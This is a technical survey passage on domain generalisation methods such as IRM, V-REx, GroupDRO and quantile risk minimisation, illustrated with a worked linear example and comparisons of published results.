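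Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (dRᵉ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The slope is zero if scaling all outputs slightly up or down would not lower the risk in that domain. For the linear predictors with a = 1 − b, and var(NY) = 2, the slope is −2b(2 − b(2 + s)). ERM on domains with s = 1 and s = 3 gives b = ½, where the slopes are −0.5 and 0.5, so slightly larger outputs would lower the risk in the first domain and slightly smaller ones would lower it in the second. Both slopes are zero only when b = 0.

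Squaring a noisy estimate of the slope gives too large a value on average, so Arjovsky and colleagues draw two batches from each domain, compute the slope on each, and multiply the two slopes to get an unbiased estimate of the square. They add this product to the loss and differentiate the total with respect to the network's weights. Their sample program for the linear example multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty at full strength, so the penalty dominates almost completely.

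*Invariant Risk Minimization* tested IRMv1 on simulated data with ten causal variables and ten effects. Some set-ups included a hidden common cause or used a rotation to mix all the variables together. Trained on three domains, IRMv1 recovered the causal weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight set-ups, and its error was usually orders of magnitude lower than ERM's.

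### How many domains IRM needs

The theory behind these results asks for far more than three domains. For d observed variables and a linear representation of rank r, meaning one that keeps r independent combinations of them, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in the training domains carries over to all domains if there are more than

d − r + d/r

training domains and they differ in sufficiently varied ways. With d = 20, that is more than 12 domains for r = 10 and more than 39 for r = 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, which is how three could be enough in the simulations.

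*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) finds that IRM often fails to beat ERM. In the paper's linear model, IRM is reliable only if the training domains outnumber the dimensions of the spurious features. Suppose that staining affects ten features whose relation to the label differs between hospitals. With three training hospitals, finding a weighted sum of these features that has the same relation to the label in all three means solving roughly three equations with ten unknown weights, so solutions generally exist. Such a sum satisfies IRM's invariance condition and lowers the training risk, but its relation to the label may differ at a fourth hospital. Camelyon17 has three training hospitals, well short of what the theory requires unless its stains vary in only one or two ways.

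Non-linear predictors can satisfy the penalty even more easily. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a predictor that agrees with the best invariant predictor on all but a small fraction p of the training observations and relies on spurious features elsewhere. It behaves almost identically to the invariant predictor on the training data, but it applies the spurious rule to most of a new domain if that domain's inputs fall mostly outside the region where the two agree. Penalties on the risk do not rule out this predictor either. Its misclassification rate can differ between training domains only through the fraction p, so the variance of these rates is at most p²/4, or 0.000025 when p is 1%. Invariance on the training data is little evidence of invariance on inputs far from them, and the same lack of overlap limits ERM.

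### The gap between IRM and IRMv1

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that IRMv1 can fail even with unlimited data, on problems very close to the ones that motivated IRM, and can do worse than ERM. The paper traces this to the gap between the penalty, which tests only linear changes to the output, and the full IRM constraint.

ColoredMNIST reduced to two bits is small enough to check by hand. Let label, shape and colour each be +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label with probability 0.1, where the real dataset has 0.25. Colour disagrees with the label with probability 0.1 in one training domain and 0.2 in the other. Under squared loss, the best predictor that ignores colour is 0.8 times the shape, with a risk of 0.36 in every domain. Another predictor also has an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero in both training domains:

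- If colour and shape agree, it outputs 0.956 times the shape.
- If they disagree, it outputs 0.294 times the shape.

Its training risks are 0.24 and 0.30, so it scores better under IRMv1. In a test domain where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, its risk is 0.76. ERM on the same training data would give nearly the same predictor, with outputs of 0.96 and 0.23 in the two cases.

The penalty is zero because two errors cancel. In the first training domain, images whose colour and shape disagree are equally likely to have either label, so the right output is 0 and 0.294 is too high. For images that agree, the right output is 0.976 and 0.956 is slightly too low. The slope at w = 1 weights each error by the number of images affected and the size of their output, so the smaller second error offsets the first. The full IRM constraint would reject the predictor, since an output of 0.294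 corresponds to an average label of 0 in one domain and 0.38 in the other. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) finds the same problem for general losses. Once the classifier is restricted to linear changes, the constraint equates averages that depend on the domain, so satisfying it no longer implies that output and label have the same relation in every domain.

In this two-bit problem, the false solution exists only if shape disagrees with the label less than about 14.6% of the time. In the real ColoredMNIST they disagree 25% of the time, so the false solution disappears. IRMv1's success on that dataset may therefore be partly due to a noise level that nobody chose for this purpose. Kamath and colleagues add that IRM is very fragile to sampling, so the problem gets worse with finite data.

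### Requiring equal risks

V-REx (variance risk extrapolation), from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), looks only at the risks themselves. It minimises

average risk + β × variance of the risks across training domains.

With β = 0 this is ERM, and as β grows without limit it forces the risks to be equal. (This β is a penalty weight and has nothing to do with the coefficients of the linear example.)

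The word "extrapolation" comes from a companion method, MM-REx, which minimises the worst risk over weighted combinations of the training risks and allows negative weights. For two domains with the lowest permitted weight at −1, this worst case is twice the larger risk minus the smaller. The ERM predictor in the linear example has risks of 0.75 at s = 1 and 1.25 at s = 3, so the extrapolated risk is 1.75, which equals its risk at s = 5 because risk is linear in s. Permitting a weight of −3 extrapolates to s = 9, where the ERM predictor has a risk of 2.75 and the causal predictor is better. The researchers found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx, and it is the version generally used.

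One V-REx step computes the average loss on a batch from each of the m domains, then the mean and variance of these averages. In the resulting gradient, domain e has the weight

(1 + 2β(Rᵉ − mean risk)) / m.

At the ERM solution, with β = 10, the weights are −2 for the domain with s = 1 and 3 for the domain with s = 3. Because the first weight is negative, the step pushes towards a higher loss in the easier domain. The coefficient b on X2 falls from 0.5 under ERM to 0.33 with β = 10 and 0.09 with β = 1,000, but it does not reach zero for any finite β.

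In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) objected that V-REx lacked a theoretical basis. They proposed a slightly different penalty on the variance and a rule for choosing its strength, and showed that their version can find an invariant predictor under certain conditions. The most important condition for recovering causes concerns the noise in the label.

### When the noise in the label changes

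Suppose that s and var(N1) are fixed, with var(N1) = 1, and that v = var(NY) differs between domains. One hospital might have less reliable diagnoses than another. The risk of aX1 + bX2 is

R = (1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)² v + b² s.

Only the middle term varies, so equal risks require b = 1. The remaining risk, a² + s, is lowest at a = 0. Strictly requiring equal risks therefore selects X2, the effect of Y, and drops X1, the cause of Y. Eastwood and colleagues derive the same result in their appendix comparing invariant risks with invariant functions. Their method tends to the same solution as its quantile level approaches 1.

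IRM handles this case differently, because noise in Y makes its relation to the cause, X1, less precise but leaves the best weight on X1 alone at 1. If s = 1, only the causal predictor and the constant zero pass IRM's test, and IRM selects the causal predictor.

A researcher looking for the causes of Y should choose X1, but someone who needs reliable predictions may prefer X2. If s = 1 and v rises to 10 in a new domain, the causal predictor has a risk of 10, while the predictor that uses only X2 has a risk of 1. Eastwood and colleagues draw this distinction and note that the causal predictor's risk can grow without limit. However, a predictor with equal risks across domains can still be worse than the causal predictor in all the training domains. With s = 10 and training domains at v = 1 and v = 3, the causal predictor has risks of 1 and 3, while the X2 predictor has a risk of 10 in both.

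IRM also does not always choose the cause, because another predictor passes its test when s is at most ¼. At s = 0.16, X2 − 0.2X1 passes, since its best multiplier is 1 at every value of v. Its risk is 0.2 in every domain, so IRM chooses it over the cause whenever the average of v across domains is above 0.2. Adding domains that differ only in v does not rule this predictor out, because its best multiplier is still 1 in each of them. A change in var(N1) does rule it out, which illustrates why the theorem on the number of domains requires them to be sufficiently varied as well as numerous.

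The table extends the comparison to other changes. It assumes enough domains, with the listed quantities varying independently of each other.

| What changes between domains | Equal risks, lowest such risk | IRM's choice |
|---|---|---|
| s | X1 | X1 |
| var(NY) | X2 | X1 if s > ¼ |
| var(N1) | Both features | Both features |
| s and var(N1) | X1 | X1 |
| var(NY) and var(N1) | X2 | X1 |
| s and var(NY) | None exists | X1 |

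The row for var(N1) alone differs from the appendix by Eastwood and colleagues, which selects whichever of X1 and X2 has the less noisy link to Y. With a = 1 − b, every value of b gives equal risks, and the risk is lowest at the ERM weight b = var(NY)/(var(NY) + s), which uses both variables. Under pure covariate shift in this example, IRM and equal risks therefore leave the ERM solution unchanged, whereas feature matching discards the cause.

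### Why the penalties need a warm-up

A predictor that always gives the same output satisfies nearly every requirement in this section. Its features have the same distribution in every domain, the gradient that IRMv1 penalises is zero if the output is zero, and its risks are equal if the label has the same distribution in all domains. Only the ordinary loss penalises this useless solution, and a strong invariance penalty can outweigh it. A freshly initialised network is close to constant, so training starts near this solution.

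The linear example reduced to X1 alone shows how the trap works. The predictor is aX1, and the IRMv1 objective in each domain is

(1 − a)² + 2 + 4λ a²(1 − a)².

The penalty is zero at a = 0 and at the correct value a = 1, with a barrier between them. If λ = 100, gradient descent in small steps from a = 0 stops at about a = 0.0025, where the gradients of the ordinary loss and the weighted penalty cancel. ERM has no barrier and reaches a = 1, and adding the penalty there changes nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues describe the same geometry in higher dimensions. The predictors with zero penalty can form several disconnected pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor, so the outcome depends on where training begins.

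Researchers therefore keep the penalty weak at first and raise it later, or train with ERM for a while before adding it. Eastwood and colleagues found that 400 initial steps of ERM on ColoredMNIST raised IRM's test accuracy from 52.5% to 69.7% and helped V-REx by a similar amount. However, ERM learns to rely on colour in this dataset, which the penalty must then undo, and the length of the warm-up is another setting to tune. Eastwood and colleagues used a single length, but they chose the strength of each penalty using test-domain performance.

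### Invariances that only some domains share

All the objectives so far require one invariance across every training domain, which can be too strict. In camera-trap pictures, for example, coat colour helps to identify animals under white flash but is absent in infrared. A representation that must be the same for both kinds of camera has to discard colour, even though colour could help to identify animals in pictures from a new white-flash camera.

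In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) study class-wise feature matching as the number of domains grows. Each new domain adds pairs to match and removes none of the existing constraints. They prove that the best representation satisfying all the constraints therefore never carries more information about the label than before, and may carry less. The theorem does not distinguish losing predictive but spurious features, which the penalty is meant to remove, from losing useful ones such as coat colour, so it is not by itself an argument against invariance.

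Their experiment bears more directly on the question. They used coloured and rotated digits, kept the total number of training images fixed, and divided them among more and more domains. With a CORAL penalty of weight 1, test accuracy peaked at 72.0% and fell to 69.4% at the largest number of domains. With a weight of 500, it peaked at 67.7% and fell to 59.8%. The decline grew steadily with the weight, which suggests the penalty is partly responsible. Smaller samples per domain may also contribute, but the comparison has no run without a penalty to separate the two effects.

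Their alternative gives the network six small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that decides how much each expert contributes to the prediction for a given image. For each class, an expert's features must match only across the domains whose images the router often sends to it. One expert could use colour for images from flash cameras while another handles infrared images. Extra loss terms make the router concentrate each image's weight on fewer experts, spread the images across the experts, and keep the experts from duplicating one another. On the digits, accuracy peaked at 75.3% and fell to 73.5%.

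Nguyen and colleagues also varied the matching while keeping the architecture fixed, on PACS, which shows the same seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches:

| Matching within the same architecture | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
| All pairs of domains | 87.1% |
| Randomly chosen pairs | 87.0% |
| Pairs chosen by the router, without the terms for decisive and balanced routing | 89.0% |
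| Full method | 90.9% |

Matching everything lowered accuracy by two percentage points compared with matching nothing. Letting the router choose the pairs avoided this loss but did not improve accuracy without the two routing terms. The full method's advantage therefore comes either from the routing terms or from their combination with selective matching, but the table has no run with the routing terms alone to distinguish the two. A training step also took about twelve times as long as in ordinary training of a standard image network, mainly because of the Wasserstein-type distance used for matching. A distance that is faster to compute cut this to about four times, but accuracy was then 89.3%, hardly better than with no matching.

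## Averages, worst cases and quantiles of risk across domains

Invariance penalties require some property to be the same across the training domains. Another group of objectives allows risk to differ between domains and ranks predictors by the average, the maximum or a quantile of their domain risks.

### The risk distribution

Eastwood and colleagues treat each new domain as a random draw from a distribution over domains. A fixed predictor's risk then varies randomly with the domain, and the distribution of that risk is the predictor's risk distribution. If the domains are hospitals, they differ in more ways than anyone can list, but a given predictor has only one risk at each hospital. The risk distribution does not distinguish between two very different hospitals where the predictor has the same risk.

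The distribution over domains can represent either possible changes at one hospital or a population of candidate hospitals. Eastwood and colleagues allow both readings, as does *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which restates their framework. A guarantee for 90% of domains therefore covers 90% of possible changes or 90% of hospitals, but not 90% of patients, because a small hospital counts as much as a large one if both are equally likely to be drawn.

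In the linear example, each domain is defined by a value of s, the variance of the noise in the effect X2. Eastwood and colleagues simulate this example by drawing s from a lognormal distribution, and on one reading of their parameters ln s is standard normal. The median of s is then 1 and its mean is 1.65, while s exceeds 3.60 in one domain in ten and 10.24 in one in a hundred. A predictor with weight b on X2 and 1 − b on X1 has risk 2(1 − b)² + b²s, so its risk varies more across domains when b is larger. With b = 0, the risk is 2 in every domain.

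### The average case

Blanchard, Lee and Scott formulated domain generalisation in 2011 as the problem of finding the predictor with the lowest expected risk on a random domain:

minimise E[Rᵉ(f)] over f, with e drawn from the distribution over domains.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) approximates minimising the average risk across domains if every training domain supplies the same amount of data. If one hospital supplies nine-tenths of the slides, it gets nine-tenths of the weight under ERM, but only the same weight as every other hospital in an average over domains.

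In the linear example, the average-case predictor has b = 2/(2 + E[s]), or 0.55. Its average risk is 0.90, less than half the causal predictor's risk of 2. But its risk is higher than the causal predictor's when s exceeds 5.30, which happens in about 5% of domains, and it reaches 3.48 at the 99% quantile of s.

Eastwood and colleagues object that a predictor with a good average can perform poorly on large subsets of domains. They cite Nagarajan and colleagues for a proof, but the theorems in that work concern linear classifiers trained on skewed data, not averages over domains. A simpler argument is that the mean constrains the tail only weakly. Since risks under squared loss cannot be negative, an average of 0.90 guarantees that at most one domain in ten has a risk of 9 or more. This guarantee is weak when another available predictor has a risk of 2 in every domain.

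### The worst case and GroupDRO

The worst-case problem replaces the expectation with a maximum:

minimise max Rᵉ(f) over f, where the maximum runs over all possible domains.

If s has no upper limit, every predictor with b ≠ 0 has an infinite worst-case risk, so minimising the worst-case risk gives the causal predictor. Its risk is higher than the average-case predictor's in 95% of domains and lower in the other 5%. Eastwood and colleagues consider such solutions too conservative because they perform worse in likely domains in exchange for protection against unlikely ones.

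A learner cannot compute a maximum over domains it has never seen. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2019, takes the maximum over the training domains instead. It can be written with a weight q_e for each domain:

minimise over f, maximise over q: Σ q_e Rᵉ(f), where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

The inner maximum puts all the weight on the domain with the highest risk. In practice, training gradually shifts weight towards the domains with the highest current loss while updating the network to lower the weighted risk.

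With training domains at s = 1 and s = 3, the second has the higher risk for any b ≠ 0. GroupDRO therefore minimises 2(1 − b)² + 3b², which gives b = 0.4. The two risks are 0.88 and 1.20, compared with 0.75 and 1.25 under ERM. At s = 10 the GroupDRO predictor has a risk of 2.32, lower than ERM's 3 but higher than the causal predictor's 2. GroupDRO protects only against mixtures of the training domains, which here means values of s between 1 and 3. MM-REx extends this range by permitting negative weights. With a lowest weight of −1, the worst case becomes the risk at s = 5 and b falls to 0.29.

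### Quantile risk minimisation

The maximum risk over all possible domains includes domains with no chance of occurring. Eastwood and colleagues first exclude these by replacing the maximum with the essential supremum, the smallest bound that holds with probability 1. The two are usually equal. Suppose the domains are rotations of an image, every range of angles has positive probability, and the risk varies continuously with the angle. A classifier that fails badly at one angle then does almost as badly at nearby angles, which together have positive probability, so the essential supremum equals the maximum.

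Their next step is to require the bound to hold with a chosen probability α rather than with certainty:

minimise t over f and t, subject to: P(Rᵉ(f) ≤ t) ≥ α.

A predictor that satisfies the constraint generalises "with risk t at level α". For a fixed f, the smallest permitted t is by definition the α-quantile of its risk distribution. Minimising over t first therefore leaves

minimise over f: the α-quantile of f's risk distribution.

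This is quantile risk minimisation (QRM). In finance, the same quantile of a distribution of losses is the value at risk.

At α = 1, QRM is the essential-supremum problem, which is normally the same as the worst-case problem. At α = 0.5, it minimises the median risk, which matches the average-case problem if the mean and median coincide for every predictor under consideration. The lognormal example violates this condition because a few very noisy domains raise the mean of s above its median. In that example, QRM matches the average-case solution at α = 0.69.

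### The exact solution in the linear example

For any b ≠ 0, the risk rises with s. The domain at the α-quantile of s is therefore also at the α-quantile of risk, and QRM minimises

2(1 − b)² + b² s_α,

where s_α is the α-quantile of s. Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = 2/(2 + s_α), with quantile risk 2s_α/(2 + s_α).

The table gives the results when ln s is standard normal. Each column after the second shows the risk at one summary of the distribution.

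| Objective | b | Mean risk | Median risk | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRM, α = 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.82 | 4.77 |
| Average case | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.49 | 3.48 |
| QRM, α = 0.9 | 0.36 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 2.13 |
| QRM, α = 0.99 | 0.16 | 1.44 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| Worst case | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each objective has the lowest value in its own column. Moving from α = 0.5 to α = 0.9 raises the median risk by 0.29 and lowers the risk at the 99% quantile by 2.64. Moving from α = 0.99 to the worst case raises the risk at every quantile in the table and lowers it only in the noisiest domains, which make up fewer than one in a hundred.

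As α approaches 1, s_α grows without limit and b approaches zero, so QRM tends to the causal predictor. This requires s to have no upper bound. If s could never exceed 3, b would fall only to 0.4, even at α = 1. If var(NY) varied instead of s, with α-quantile v_α, the solution would be b = v_α/(v_α + s), which puts more weight on the effect X2 as α rises.

QRM also has a solution when both variances change and no predictor has equal risks across domains. Suppose s and var(NY) vary independently, each with the lognormal distribution above. A predictor that weights X1 and X2 equally then has a 99% quantile risk less than half that of a predictor using either feature alone, because the two noise terms are rarely both large in the same domain.

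With few domains, many values of α give the same quantile. If s = 1 and s = 3 are the only domains and are equally likely, QRM gives b = 0.67 for any α up to 0.5 and b = 0.4 for any higher α. Setting α to 0.9 or 0.99 then gives different results only if the learner assumes something about risks beyond those it has observed.

### The superquantile

A quantile does not depend on how high the risk is in the domains above it. If s becomes a hundred times larger in the noisiest 5% of domains, its 90% quantile stays at 3.60, so QRM at α = 0.9 still chooses b = 0.36, although the average risk in those domains rises to about 110. If those domains are hospitals with old scanners, all of the added risk falls on their patients, while the risk bound for 90% of hospitals still holds.

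The superquantile, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), takes these domains into account. For a continuous risk distribution, it is the mean risk over the worst 1 − α share of domains:

SQ_α(f) = E[R | R ≥ the α-quantile of R].

In the linear example, minimising the superquantile means replacing s_α with the mean of s above its α-quantile. At α = 0.9 this mean is 6.42, so b falls to 0.24, compared with 0.36 under QRM. When the noisiest 5% of domains become a hundred times noisier, b drops to 0.005, close to the causal predictor. Because of this sensitivity, a few domains with corrupted labels can dominate the superquantile. It is also hard to estimate, because it depends on the part of the distribution with the fewest observations.

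The superquantile is also easier to minimise. Eastwood and colleagues use a known identity to write it as

SQ_α(f) = min over t of: t + E[max(R − t, 0)] / (1 − α).

For a linear predictor under squared loss, the risk in each domain is a convex function of the weights, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Subtracting t, cutting off at zero, averaging over domains and minimising over t all preserve convexity, so the superquantile is convex too. A neural network's risk is not convex in the weights, so the superquantile loses this advantage.

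The quantile of risk can be non-convex even in a simple problem. Suppose Y = X in one domain and Y = −X in another, both equally likely, and X has mean zero and variance 1. The predictor θX has risks (1 − θ)² and (1 + θ)². At α = 0.5, the quantile is the smaller of the two, which is zero at θ = 1 and θ = −1 but rises to 1 at θ = 0. Gradient descent can end at either solution, and each has zero risk in one domain and a risk of 4 in the other. The superquantile at the same level is the larger of the two risks, which has a single minimum at θ = 0.

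In an appendix, Eastwood and colleagues connect the superquantile to distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst expected risk over a set of distributions. The superquantile equals the highest average risk that reweighting the domains can produce if no domain's weight grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − α). With m equally likely domains, each weight can be at most 1/(m(1 − α)).

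At α = 0, every weight must be 1/m, which gives the average. Once α reaches 1 − 1/m, a single domain can take all the weight, which gives GroupDRO. (The full set of weights corresponds to the worst case, although the appendix mentions GroupDRO directly after the case α = 0.) For the domains s = 1 and s = 3, α = 0.25 limits each weight to two-thirds. The noisier domain receives this maximum weight, which gives b = 0.46, between ERM's 0.5 and GroupDRO's 0.4.

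QRM does not fit this scheme because, with finitely many domains, the quantile is the risk of the one domain at the chosen rank, and the domains above it have no weight.

### Choosing the level

Eastwood and colleagues present α as easier to interpret than the penalty weights of earlier methods, and suggest that people could specify it for medical applications. A hospital group can discuss whether a classifier should meet its target at 90% or 99% of sites, but it has no comparable basis for choosing between penalty weights of 100 and 1,000.

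In their own experiments, they chose α differently. On Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed benchmark, they sampled it at random between 0.5 and 0.99 along with other settings. One of their two selection rules used accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. On ColoredMNIST, they tried five values from 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 − e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and chose among them using data from the test domain. With two training domains, such values cannot describe a rate of failure and instead work as another penalty weight.

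Selecting α by average performance also undermines the purpose of having it. In the linear example, this would always lead to α = 0.69, where QRM matches the average-case solution. Validation data can show the drawbacks of each value of α, but someone must still decide which drawbacks matter more.

Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, argue that this decision belongs to the operator who uses the model, such as a doctor, and not to the engineer who trains it. The engineer may have data from hospitals across Europe without knowing where the software will be used. The doctor knows the site and the consequences of an error, and different doctors may reasonably want different levels of caution. In the table above, if the engineer guesses wrong and supplies the median predictor to someone who needs protection at the 99% level, that person faces a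 risk of 4.77 instead of 1.67.

Their solution is a model that takes the level as a second input, so the operator can set it at deployment without retraining. They use the superquantile, whose level λ runs from 0 for the average to 1 for the worst case. They considered letting operators weight the training domains directly, but such weights are hard to interpret and might lead operators to favour the easy domains. In the linear example, the model would be X1 + b(λ)(X2 − X1), with b falling from 0.55 at λ = 0 to 0.24 at λ = 0.9 and 0.12 at λ = 0.99.

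A sufficiently flexible model could be optimal at every level at once. A limited one has to trade levels off against each other, and averaging the objectives over a fixed distribution of λ would commit the engineer to a preference again. Each training step therefore works as follows:

1. Draw several values of λ and compute the model's risk in every training domain at each value.
2. Combine the domain risks at each λ into a superquantile and compute its gradient.
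3. Find the distribution over λ whose average gradient is shortest, and step against that gradient.

Singh and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind improves the objective at some levels without worsening it at any others, until no such step exists. The proof assumes exact gradients, but the practical algorithm estimates them from samples.

They measure success by maximum regret, the largest gap over all λ between a model's superquantile risk and that of a model trained for that λ. In one test, models predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, with the four seasons of one year as training domains and those of the next year as test domains. Maximum regret was 0.42 for their method, 0.66 for a worst-case predictor and 4.81 for an average-case predictor. A model that also took λ as an input but was trained on uniformly drawn values of λ scored 0.72. With four training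 domains, however, every λ from 0.75 upwards gives the same training objective.

Eastwood and colleagues test EQRM, their algorithm for minimising an estimated quantile of risk, on coloured digits. In the ten training domains, one relation between colour and label is more common than its opposite. The table gives accuracy in three test domains.

| Method | Common relation | Colour uninformative | Opposite relation |
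|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| GroupDRO | 54.1% | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| V-REx | 72.7% | 69.5% | 68.5% |
| EQRM | 67.8% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Singh and colleagues | 95.8% | 69.5% | 70.3% |

The last row looks best overall, but it combines different predictors, with a low λ in the first domain and a high λ in the other two. Every other row uses the same predictor throughout. To match the last row's results, an operator would have to know which kind of domain they were in, which is different from having a particular attitude to risk.

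An operator with such knowledge may not need a risk level. In the linear example, X2 − X1 has variance 2 + s, which a hospital could estimate from its own unlabelled data. It could then set b = 2/(2 + s) directly and do better than with any fixed level. This would be domain adaptation, since it uses data from the test domain. The case for choosing λ at deployment is strongest when the operator has no such data but knows how serious a failure would be.

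Singh and colleagues acknowledge that operators may struggle to say how risk-averse they are, and that training for a continuum of levels of risk aversion takes more computation. For a small model, an engineer could train separate predictors at a few levels and let the operator compare the resulting risk distributions.

Following the statistician Peter Walley, they also argue that assuming a distribution over domains amounts to assuming that training and test data come from the same distribution. This is true of a single data point, because drawing a hospital and then one of its patients is the same as drawing a patient from the pooled population. But patients at one hospital share its scanner and staining, so a model's errors on them tend to occur together. The pooled distribution determines the average risk but not how risk varies between hospitals, and quantiles of risk depend on that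 variation. Walley's objection has more force against the claim that anyone knows the distribution over hospitals, or that the next hospital will come from it.

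## Estimating and minimising the quantile from a few domains

QRM is defined on the distribution of risk over all possible domains, which no learner observes. With three training hospitals, a learner has only three risks for each predictor and must estimate from these how the risk varies across other hospitals. Eastwood and colleagues proposed empirical QRM (EQRM), an algorithm that fits a smooth distribution to the training risks and minimises a quantile of that distribution.

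### The steps of EQRM

One training step on m domains runs as follows:

1. Average the loss over a batch of data from each domain. This gives m risks, R₁ to R_m.
2. Fit a distribution to these m numbers.
3. Compute the α-quantile of the fitted distribution.
4. Compute the gradient of this quantile with respect to the network's weights and take a small step against it.

The fitted distribution changes at every step because the risks change. Any family of distributions works if its parameters and quantile are differentiable functions of the risks.

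The simplest choice is a Gaussian with the mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂ of the training risks, where the variance has m − 1 in its denominator. Its α-quantile is

μ̂ + Φ⁻¹(α) σ̂.

Here Φ⁻¹(α) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability α. It is 0 at α = 0.5, 1.28 at α = 0.9 and 3.09 at α = 0.999.

If nothing is known about the shape of the risk distribution, Eastwood and colleagues use a kernel density estimate. This puts a Gaussian bump of width h on each training risk and averages the bumps:

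P(R ≤ t) = (1/m) Σ Φ((t − Rᵢ)/h).

The quantile of this mixture has no closed form, so the algorithm finds it by halving an interval 32 times. The default rule sets the width h, called the bandwidth, to (4/(3m))^0.2 σ̂. This is 0.92σ̂ for two domains and 0.27σ̂ for a thousand, so the assumed shape of the bumps matters much more when there are few domains.

In the linear example with training domains at s = 1 and s = 3, the two risks of a predictor with a = 1 − b differ by 2b². Their standard deviation is therefore √2 b², and the Gaussian version minimises

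2(1 − b)² + (2 + 1.414 Φ⁻¹(α)) b².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = 2/(4 + 1.414 Φ⁻¹(α)).

At α = 0.5 this is the ERM solution, b = 0.5. At α = 0.76 it is the GroupDRO solution, b = 0.4, and any higher α puts less weight on the effect X2 than GroupDRO does.

### Why the fit is smooth

Without smoothing, no quantile can exceed the largest training risk. The ERM predictor has risks of 0.75 and 1.25 in the two domains, so its raw 90% and 99% quantiles are both 1.25. Using raw quantiles amounts to assuming that no new domain is harder than the hardest training domain. Smoothing puts some probability on higher risks, which raises the 90% quantile to 1.45 with the Gaussian fit and 1.53 with the kernel fit.

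The table gives the coefficient b that minimises each estimate.

| Estimate of the quantile | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training risks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gaussian fit | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Kernel fit, default bandwidth | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

This result requires more than a tail beyond the largest training risk. If the bandwidth were fixed, the gradient of the quantile would be a weighted average of the domains' gradients, with positive weights proportional to the height of each domain's bump at the quantile. As α approaches 1, the quantile moves into the far tail, where the bump on the largest risk dominates, so the algorithm would approach GroupDRO and b would stop at 0.4.

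The default rule instead ties the bandwidth to the spread of the risks. A predictor with more widely spread risks gets wider bumps and hence a higher quantile, so minimising the quantile encourages similar risks across domains. Training can achieve this partly by raising the risk in the easier domain.

Other bandwidth rules can lose this property. Silverman's rule of thumb sets h to m^(−0.2) times the smaller of σ̂ and the interquartile range divided by 1.34. Suppose a predictor has the same risk in nine training domains and a higher risk in the tenth. The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values, and h are then both zero. The estimated quantile never exceeds the tenth domain's risk, however close α is to 1, so minimising it does not force that risk down to the level of the other nine.

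Eastwood and colleagues found that Silverman's rule performed very well, the default rule performed well, and a rule based on the median distance between risks performed poorly. But the default is the only one of the three that guarantees equal risks as α approaches 1.

### How well a few risks determine a quantile

Suppose that ln s is standard normal, so that the true 90% quantile of s is 3.60. For a fixed predictor, risk is linear in s, so estimating its quantile amounts to estimating that of s. Training domains at s = 1 and s = 3 give a Gaussian estimate of 3.81, which is close by chance. Two domains at s = 0.8 and s = 1.2 are an equally plausible draw, but they give an estimate of 1.36.

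More domains remove this element of luck but not the error from assuming the wrong shape. With unlimited domains, the Gaussian fit would put the 90% quantile at 4.42, which is too high, and the 99% quantile at 6.68, well below the true 10.24. The kernel fit adapts to the true shape as domains are added. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization in Meta Learning* (2024) compared a kernel estimate with the raw sample quantile in meta-learning, where a model trains on many tasks instead of many domains. When the tasks were fitting sine curves, the kernel estimate was more accurate, and its error fell faster as the number of tasks grew.

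One of the two criticisms of EQRM in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) is that kernel estimation is difficult with few domains, whereas the paper's matching method needs only two. EQRM also runs with two domains, but its α then has little connection with a true quantile, as the example shows.

The other criticism is that training selects a predictor for its low risks in the training domains, so those risks may be distributed differently from its risks in new domains. The paper says that Eastwood and colleagues do not address this gap. This is too harsh, since their generalisation bound holds for all predictors in the class at once, including the one that training selects. But the bound is tight only with many domains, so the criticism still applies to datasets with three or four.

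### The relation to V-REx

The Gaussian objective adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the risks to their mean. V-REx, the equal-risks penalty described earlier, adds a multiple of the variance. Eastwood and colleagues write V-REx as m μ̂ + β σ̂² and divide by m, which gives

μ̂ + (β σ̂/m) σ̂.

This has the same value as the Gaussian objective if

β = m Φ⁻¹(α)/σ̂.

The relation holds for one predictor at a time. As training brings the risks closer together, σ̂ shrinks, so a fixed α corresponds to an increasingly large β.

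The formula equates the values of the two objectives but not their gradients. The gradient of σ̂² is 2σ̂ times the gradient of σ̂, so the two methods take the same step when β is half the value given by the formula. In the linear example at α = 0.9, the Gaussian solution is b = 0.34 with σ̂ = 0.17, and the formula gives β = 15.3. V-REx has its minimum at b = 0.30 with this β, and at b = 0.34 with β = 7.7.

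With two training domains, the Gaussian version also has a simple relation to MM-REx, the companion method that allows negative domain weights. The gradient gives the domains the weights

½ + 0.707 Φ⁻¹(α) for the higher risk and ½ − 0.707 Φ⁻¹(α) for the lower.

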